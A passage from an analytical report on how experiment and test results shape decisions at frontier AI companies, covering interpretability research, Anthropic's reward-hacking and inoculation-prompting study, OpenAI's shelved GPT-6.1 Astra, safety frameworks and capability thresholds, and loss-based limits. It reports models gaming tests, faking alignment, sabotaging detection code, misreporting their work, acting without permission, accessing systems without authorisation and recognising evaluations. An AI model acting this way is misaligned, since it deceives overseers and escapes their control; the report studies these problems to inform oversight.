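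The main objection is that the Google DeepMind team chose a task that suited the baseline, a probe. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must already know what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder might show them something they hadn't thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues made this case later in 2025 in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. In an exercise Anthropic ran in March 2025, four teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The Google DeepMind team had itself found sparse autoencoders fairly helpful for noticing flaws in datasets, and said they were neither useless nor something everyone should drop.

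The objection limits what the experiment shows, but the decision was about as limited. The team wanted to know whether the method should remain a main line of research, and the method's failure to beat a much cheaper tool on a useful task was relevant evidence. A good result would presumably have kept the programme going. The case is also more persuasive because the result was unwelcome, and acting on it meant giving up some of the value of the team's own earlier work.

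In December 2025 the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from attempting near-complete reverse-engineering of networks to working on specific safety problems. It would measure progress on proxy tasks for those problems and try the simplest method first. That month Google DeepMind also released a second Gemma Scope, with sparse autoencoders for newer models, so the change was one of emphasis. Linear probes found more practical use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported that their work on probes had informed the misuse detectors Google uses with its Gemini models.

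### Anthropic's instruction to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating the test instead of doing the task. In a programming exercise, a model might write code that exits early and reports that every check has passed. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied the consequences of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

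The team continued pretraining a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming exercises. They then gave it reinforcement learning on real exercises from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to those cheats. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be well aligned and cooperated with fictional attackers. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

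Ordinary safety training on chat conversations only partly fixed this. The model then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a company that relies on chat-style tests could miss the problem. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did making the safety training more varied.

The researchers' surprising remedy was to add an instruction during reinforcement learning that began "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explained that this would help them understand the exercises. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A milder instruction, telling the model that the task was unusual and it only had to make the grading program pass, also worked.

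The researchers' explanation is that a model learns from its pretraining text that cheating goes together with other bad conduct. If training rewards the model for cheating against its instructions, it becomes more like a character who would do that, including in its other conduct. If the instructions permit the cheat, the same action no longer suggests a bad character. People similarly distinguish lying in a party game that requires it from other lying. Permitting the cheat in this way is called inoculation prompting, and two other research groups had described versions of it in October 2025.

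Anthropic said in its summary, *From shortcuts to sabotage*, that it had begun using inoculation prompting to train Claude, as a backstop for cheats that get past its other defences. That is a reasonable role. Permission to cheat doesn't teach a model to solve the problem, and a model that cheats on nearly every exercise is of little use as a programmer, so developers still have to repair the exercises.

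The experiment probably caused the change, though the exact dates are uncertain because Anthropic reported the finding and its use together. Telling a model to cheat so that it will behave better is such a strange idea that a company would be unlikely to adopt it without evidence. In that respect the case is stronger than many of the successes that companies describe, where the experiment supported what everyone already wanted to do. Anthropic also risked little by acting on the finding, since the change took only a few words in a prompt and required no public commitment, unlike the release decisions it makes under its safety policy.

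The experiment's relevance to Claude is less certain. The exercises were real, but the researchers had taught the model about the cheats and picked exercises where the cheats would work. A production model's training includes fewer such exercises and much more safety training. The 75% to 90% reduction is therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence of how much inoculation prompting improves the models Anthropic sells.

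### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its models several times in 2026. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The delay was short. On 3 September, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and paying customers would get it in the coming days. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level, and it restricted the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

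The autumn decision concerned the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed it would not release the model. Later events also point to a cancellation. The next Astra, which arrived on 17 November, was GPT-6.2, and *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) compared it with GPT-6 Astra as the previous release. A smaller model of the cancelled generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, did reach customers.

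According to Zeff, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that GPT-6.1 Astra had performed poorly on alignment tests and had become worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help, and Beaumont reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

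When OpenAI launched the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a test designed to check for this, so a later version could at best match that result. OpenAI had also said that staying within authorised scope was one way GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than the model before it. Releasing a successor that was worse at this less than two months later would have been hard to explain.

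A test result was probably decisive, though only OpenAI can know for certain. The company had planned a launch, but its researchers raised concerns during internal testing and it cancelled. It cited only the regressions, and with better scores it would presumably have kept to its October plan. But it published no scores with the announcement, and "didn't quite meet the bar" is hard to interpret without knowing where the bar was or whether anyone had set it before the tests.

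The timing also raises doubt about whether the scores alone led to the cancellation. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for a slowdown, and the White House was to host AI executives the day after the announcement. In a quieter month, OpenAI might have responded to the same scores by releasing the model with a warning in the system card. It also gave up fairly little by cancelling, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and its eventual replacement arrived seven weeks after the announcement.

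GPT-6.2 Astra makes it even harder to infer what standard OpenAI used for releasing models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which goes through the system card, reports OpenAI's summary that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That sounds similar to the dishonesty that contributed to GPT-6.1 Astra being held back, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The new regression may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have considered an omission less serious than a false report. With both models' scores, outsiders could check whether OpenAI had applied the same standard to each.

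A poor result on an alignment test is more believable than a good one. A model may behave well only because it recognised the test, but one that deceives its users during a test is unlikely to be more honest outside it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz therefore expects alignment scores to become more misleading over time, and treats similar scores from a newer model as a sign that alignment has worsened. If this is right, OpenAI had better evidence for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than for releasing its replacement.

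The cancellation also fits the rule that OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o episode. In spring 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and in autumn 2026 poor results on deception helped to stop a launch. But other things changed in the sixteen months between, including that models can now do far more damage, so the rule may not be the reason for the difference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI a fair bit of credit for the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be making it.

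### How cases become public

Experiments sometimes change what frontier companies do. Google DeepMind redirected a research team, Anthropic changed a training method, and OpenAI probably gave up a planned product, each after a result that supported the decision. The GPT-4o update shows that experiments can influence decisions just as much when their results are misleading.

These cases don't show how often this happens, because companies largely choose which cases outsiders hear about. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it explained at length only the one that users had already noticed was broken. Google DeepMind's researchers routinely publish their work, so their negative results are easier to find than a product team's. Anthropic had a reason to publicize its case because it had a discovery to announce, and the cancellation of Astra made OpenAI look careful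 when it badly needed to.

We are least likely to hear about launches that went ahead despite a bad result and did no visible harm, because the company gains nothing by describing them and users have nothing to complain about. Experiments that quietly changed a decision are also missing, including the hundreds of ablations behind an ordinary training run. The published cases could therefore overstate or understate how often experiments change decisions.

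Four cases cannot show whether experiments settle most important decisions or one in a thousand. Estimating the share would require a list of decisions chosen without regard to how they turned out, along with the test results staff had at the time and what they then did. Marin's public log comes close to this for training recipes. For releases, we would learn more from even a simple record of how often expert testers object, and how often the company launches anyway, than from another post-mortem.

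## Safety thresholds and the measurements they depend on

If a company announces beforehand how it will act on test results, it is much easier to tell whether the tests influence its releases. Frontier companies have partly done this in *safety frameworks*, public policies that specify which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, or even to develop, without further safeguards. These policies depend on tests that can show when a model is still below the danger level. In early 2026 Anthropic found that most of its automated tests for one important ability could no longer show this, and it had to decide what would count as evidence instead.

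### From a threat to a safeguard

A safety framework begins with a threat, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon. Staff set a capability threshold at the point where a model could give serious help. Nobody can test the threat itself, so staff choose exercises that need similar skills and decide what score would worry them. The framework then lists the safeguards the company must have once a model reaches the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an "if-then" relationship. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of how well the safeguards work must also reach a set level, and the company should pause development or release until it does.

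Anthropic's policy, as of February 2026, set thresholds for models that do AI research. The company feared that such models could speed up AI progress so much that its methods for assessing and reducing risk would stop working. A model would reach the threshold called AI R&D-4 once it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely. Anthropic tested for this with research exercises, such as making a piece of code run faster. A model over the threshold would require strong protection against theft of its weights and a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The next threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic expected to need much stronger safeguards at that point but had not worked out the details.

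OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. A model with "high" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "critical" capability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development too. That probably explains why OpenAI paused some internal activities while it was testing GPT-6 Astra. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company runs early-warning tests that should alert it before a model reaches one. It then has to make a safety case before release, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

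Many of these tests can rule out a dangerous capability but can't confirm one. A model that fails an eight-hour research exercise almost certainly can't replace a researcher, but one that passes might be good only at short, well-defined exercises. As models improve, more of them get high scores, and the decision depends increasingly on what the company does when it doesn't know whether a model is dangerous.

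### Who can object to a release

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Low scores aren't surprising, since the criteria come from industries that have managed danger for decades, but most of these companies could probably have done better by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

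An assessment of twelve companies' safety frameworks found that most left the companies a lot of discretion over important actions, using phrases such as "may consider" about a pause in development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or could veto it. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and it scored 75% on that criterion, where the median was zero. Seven of the companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors, and all twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Several judged risk partly by comparison with their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

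These scores rate only what the documents say, so a company with a vague framework could have a forceful safety team, and one with a detailed framework could ignore it. The criteria also build on an earlier SaferAI proposal, and another group might have weighted them differently. Still, it matters who can object when a test is inconclusive, because the decision then depends on people's judgment. At Anthropic, one team tests a model and another criticises its findings, but the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide which safeguards the model needs. The critics can object but cannot block the decision, and the chief executive is also responsible for selling the model.

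The law gives companies a mixed incentive to make their frameworks more precise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that commits to "consider" a pause can comply much more easily than one that promises to pause at a particular score.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

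Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had not previously needed. They included stronger protection for the model's weights and filters to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out that earlier models were over the threshold for these safeguards, but it could not do so for Opus 4. It treated this uncertainty as sufficient reason to apply them, although it had not established that the model was over the threshold.

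This rule is sensible when leaving out needed safeguards would do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose a company thinks a model has a 10% chance of being over the threshold, and that safeguards would prevent the resulting harm. Adding them is then worthwhile if the harm would be more than ten times as bad as the safeguards' drawbacks, which seems very likely for biological weapons. The company doesn't need a better test to decide, although one might help it avoid blocking harmless requests.

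The case is also a fairly good example of test results influencing a release. Anthropic had set the threshold beforehand, and clearly low scores would presumably have let it release Opus 4 with the older safeguards. The result was ambiguous, but Anthropic still acted on it because it had required itself to show that the model was below the threshold.

### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

By the time Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had passed most of the company's automated tests for AI R&D-4.

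| Exercise | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up specialised chip code | 100 times faster | 190 times (427 with experimental software) |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Complete a set of small research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 66% |

In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that these tests were saturated or close to it, no longer helped to rule the threshold out, and would probably be dropped. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff on whether three months of improvements to the surrounding software and tools would more likely than not enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

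Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes or likely. Some had given other answers inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. According to the company, all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

Following up on inconsistent answers was reasonable, but Anthropic describes contacting only the people whose answers suggested the threshold had been reached. This could lower the count but not raise it. If the question confused people, some of the eleven who said no may have had a harder threshold in mind than the real one, and nobody seems to have asked them. The five who said yes also knew that their employer was asking them to explain an inconvenient answer. Even without these problems, if 16 randomly chosen people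 all say no, up to about 17% of the staff could still disagree.

Anthropic also had not decided in advance how many yes answers would mean that the model was over the threshold. It said only that it would broadly expect "many" for such a model. Readers therefore can't tell what the company would have concluded if the five yes answers, 31% of the total, had stood.

The same people estimated that Opus 4.6 made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. Ten days' work would take a little under eight days at 30% and a day and a quarter at 700%. Some of that spread is probably real, since the sample included infrastructure maintainers as well as researchers. But people can also badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as a randomised trial with software developers found. Anthropic's earlier surveys concentrated on heavy users and produced higher estimates, so comparing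 results over time would mix changes in the model with changes in who answered.

Anthropic was more open about the weaknesses of its assessment than a summary of the survey suggests. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", described its position as a grey zone, and thought models in the near future would very probably cross the threshold. It also disclosed that staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A misaligned model could in principle have interfered with its own assessment, though Anthropic judged this unlikely.

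The best defence is that the survey made little difference to the safeguards. AI R&D-4 required protection against theft, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about misaligned goals. When Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a case for every more capable model, to avoid relying on subjective judgements like this one. It removed some passages from the public version of the resulting Sabotage Risk Report but let its internal stress-testing team and other technical staff read them. Because the safeguards were already in place or promised, the survey mostly determined whether Anthropic had to declare that its model was over the threshold. That is a weak use of evidence, but much less dangerous than dropping a safeguard because 16 people thought it unnecessary. The order of events is harder to defend, because Anthropic planned to publish the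 written case only after the launch, too late to inform the decision.

Anthropic also changed a threshold for biological weapons. In one trial, PhD-level experts with access to the model wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 errors would have been an important warning sign. After consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8, because even a few errors can ruin a protocol in a real laboratory. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change didn't affect this result, but future models can now help experts considerably more before triggering the warning. The trial is also a poor guide to progress between models, because participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. A change in errors could come from the model or from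 the time allowed.

### METR's review and the critics

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, reviewed two of Anthropic's documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the report's evidence generally clear, though METR wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic shared the unredacted report with METR on 3 March, so this outside check also came after the release.

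In the second document, a broader risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this, and that the staff survey provided little evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen non-public material, including a draft of an internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions, so its objection wasn't simply that Anthropic had kept the good evidence private.

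METR criticised Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not replace researchers, but there is little sign that the model could. Staff reported that it struggled to revise its plans and lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions. Anthropic also found many real tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. METR expected the company to revise the public report, so the review probably improved the reasoning. The review came three months after the launch, so it could not have affected the decision to release the model.

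Some critics objected more to the procedure than to this particular decision. In February, Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, judged it correct to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards but wrote that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for a future Opus 5. SmarterX, an AI education business, told readers that the decision came down to a survey of 16 employees. This is slightly unfair, because Anthropic also considered other evidence and two executives made the final decision. But their discretion is little reassurance if the survey was their main evidence.

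The criticism of the process is fair, since Anthropic had already warned in the Opus 4.5 system card that ruling out these thresholds was becoming "increasingly difficult". But harder tests take time to build, and a test that takes a person several weeks is expensive to run and grade. A company that releases a new model every few months may finish such a test only after releasing the model it was meant for.

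### What Anthropic measures now

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy around regular risk reports, and it relies less on whether a model passes particular exercises. One replacement is a general index of capability. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, explains that Anthropic introduced it into its safety evaluations with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it gave to a limited group in April 2026. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, using a statistical method that exam boards also use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In its basic form, the expected score on a benchmark is

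1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. By fitting these numbers to many models and benchmarks at once, analysts can place a model on the scale even if it has taken only some of the tests.

The formula also implies that score gains shrink as a benchmark saturates. An improvement that raises a model's score from 50% to 62% on one benchmark would raise it from 98% to only 98.8% on an easier one with the same *s*. With 500 questions, the second gain is barely more than one standard error. The index compensates by giving more weight to harder benchmarks, but people still need to write those benchmarks.

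A general index can show whether progress is speeding up, which might mean that models are doing more of the research, but it can't easily show the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method invented by people could therefore look much like automated research. A more basic problem, according to Lewis's *General capability* (2026), is that nobody has a scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of extra capability, so a steeper line may partly reflect how the index stretches the differences between models.

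Anthropic has also begun to measure AI research itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of that research AI performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. These measurements are closer to the original threat than a coding exercise is, and outsiders could check more than a survey's final count. But a company that measures this way learns of the danger as it arrives, whereas a test before release should give some warning.

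Better measures haven't solved the problem yet. The full title of METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 that companies should compare models by their pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so each can be calculated from the other. No model can predict everything people write, so the loss still distinguishes between models after they have all passed an exam.

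OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code. It keeps this code private, so its models should not have seen the answers in training. Its researchers already trusted this test. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them joking that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and its best internal model had reached 0.732 by November.

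Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Safety frameworks have the same structure, but their limits depend on tests for specific dangers rather than on a general measure. A company can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives it a warning while it can still decide how to continue.

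Researchers can use a scaling law to predict a large model's loss quite well from small models, but they can't predict which abilities will appear at which loss. This makes loss a weak basis for a safety threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted where on the scale particular capabilities would fall. OpenAI could identify 0.76 as the level for major mathematical results only after it had a model that produced them. Setting a limit at 0.70 would mean guessing where the next unexpected capability will appear.

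### Whether the acceleration is real

Two days after Pachocki's post, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

The sevenfold ratio depends partly on how slow the earlier period was. Most of the early improvement came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that the loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI was making most of its progress in post-training during that time, so some of the acceleration may be a return to pretraining after a long pause, which is less alarming than the same acceleration following steady effort.

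Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The test text was code, and companies have been training recent models on more code. A model's loss on code could therefore fall quickly while its ability to predict other text improved much less. Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the curve but thought it possible, noting that OpenAI admitted to using a small amount of test data. He also mentioned that OpenAI had changed how its models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the earlier part of the curve but would not explain a fall that began in 2026.

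In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov checked whether the choice of text matters. He measured the loss of 19 reasoning models with public weights on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. The results were strongly correlated across the mixtures, and his main conclusions hardly changed. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, although Ivanov had no access to OpenAI's models, and a company could have changed its training data more sharply than the developers of these 19 did.

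As a second check, Anthropic's own figures show its loss falling by 0.034 in the 23 months from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by 0.025 in the seven months from April to November 2026. The recent fall is about 2.4 times as fast, and it looks steeper than it otherwise would because the last figure comes from an unreleased model. So a different company with its own test data also saw an acceleration, but a much smaller one. The recent speed-up is probably real, but a factor of seven is a poor estimate of its size across the industry.

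### Similar loss, different capability

Anthropic published those figures on 4 December in a reply by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling law paper. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised OpenAI's openness and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The most obvious is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, report his examples. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

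| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss gives something like a lower bound on a model's capability. A model with a low loss is probably capable, but one with a high loss may be too.

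Ivanov estimated how much this matters by fitting a formula that predicts a model's capability from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If frontier companies are similar, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress (the 95% range for the remaining speed is 35% to 75%). Ivanov notes that slowing progress by half may still be worthwhile, and could even be the right amount. But he measured progress while companies were free to improve both stages of training. Under a limit, they would move people and chips into the stage they could still improve, so progress would probably slow by less than he estimated.

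### What a limit would reward

Companies currently have good reason to measure loss accurately for their own use, because it helps them choose training recipes. A limit on how low loss can go would give them a reason to record a higher figure, and Kaplan argues that they could do so while sacrificing almost nothing. Loss usually drops towards the end of pretraining as the learning rate falls, so a company could raise the final figure by changing the learning rate schedule. It could also add other training objectives or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. The finished product might be just as good after reinforcement learning. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text is infinite, but it could be brilliant at everything else.

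A company would find it harder to fake a low score on a capability index, since it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the one it had. Kaplan's comparison is fair, but it doesn't apply to models used only internally, because nobody outside the company sees them. A model could also deliberately underperform on capability tests, though it is harder to imagine one doing this with loss. Both measures need outside inspectors who can see how the company produced the number.

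Kaplan's most important argument is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to cheat to get high scores, as in the company's earlier experiments on reward hacking. Companies might also get around the limit by adding ordinary text prediction to the reinforcement learning stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites Kaplan's point that companies could use the delay to find better training methods and later make up some of the lost time.

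Anthropic compared four models that had gone into post-training together, as evidence that stronger base models are easier to align. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, four models are a very small sample. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, and Kaplan acknowledges that its good behaviour may partly reflect recognising the test.

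OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes that there is evidence for this. He answers that companies can use the same stronger base models to build better monitors, but he can't yet show that monitors will improve faster than models learn to evade them. Neither company has done the experiment that would settle the dispute, which would have to compare equally capable models trained with different mixtures of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

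Kaplan proposes to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. This would close the largest gap in Pachocki's scheme, though Pachocki had also envisaged other measurements. But it would bring back the problems of saturation and unequal units. A company would also need a rule for when the four measures conflict, because otherwise it could wait until any one of them supported going ahead.

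### A delay without a threshold

Dario Amodei postponed Anthropic's next pretraining run by at least six weeks while the two chief scientists were debating which number should make companies slow down. No incident had prompted the decision, and he did not attribute it to a model crossing a threshold. He also proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, so that evaluators have time to examine it.

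Anthropic had measurements that might have worried its leaders. In November, its best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. By comparison, Fable 5.1 had scored 4.7 points above Fable 5. People who had seen those figures probably didn't ignore them, but the stated reason for the delay was that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard. Nobody outside the company can say which score would have changed the length of the delay or made it unnecessary.

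A decision by judgement can still be a good one. If tests have saturated and the next model may be much stronger, a company that waits for a result proving danger will already have built the dangerous model. Anthropic followed similar reasoning with Opus 4, when it added safeguards because it couldn't rule the danger out. But Opus 4 had a threshold and a matching list of safeguards, so outsiders could see what the company had to do when it was uncertain. In January Anthropic can resume training because its security and alignment have improved, or because six weeks have passed and competitors have not stopped. For outsiders to tell which, Anthropic would have to publish its standard for resuming before announcing that it has met it.

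## Randomised trials of expert judgement and of hypothesis testing in firms

Sixteen Anthropic employees estimated how much Claude Opus 4.6 sped up their work, but none of them could see how long the same work would have taken without it. Measuring a tool's effect on a task requires comparing the task with the tool and without it. People normally do each task only once, so survey respondents have to imagine the other case. Case studies have the same problem, since nobody can see how a company would have done if it had made its decisions differently.

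People who use AI may have been faster to begin with or had more suitable tasks, so comparing them with people who don't use it can't isolate the tool's effect. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool at random. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the tool. The result holds only for the people, tasks and tools in the trial, which is a serious limit when the tools change every few months.

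Some trials have checked whether informed people can judge AI's effects without an experiment. If they can, a company could often skip the experiment. Other trials have tested whether learning to state and test hypotheses improves business decisions.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 experienced programmers. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took two hours on average. They had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. For each task, the programmer first forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and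 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Outside experts did even worse. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier companies, predicted 38%. They had detailed information about the study, and the researchers offered to pay them more for accurate answers.

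The developers weren't bad at forecasting in general, since their predictions of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. A likely reason they misjudged the effect of AI tools is that developers find out how long every task took, but never how long it would have taken the other way. If so, years of using the tools wouldn't correct the mistake.

Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size contributed to the slowdown, and warned against assuming that AI slows programmers everywhere.

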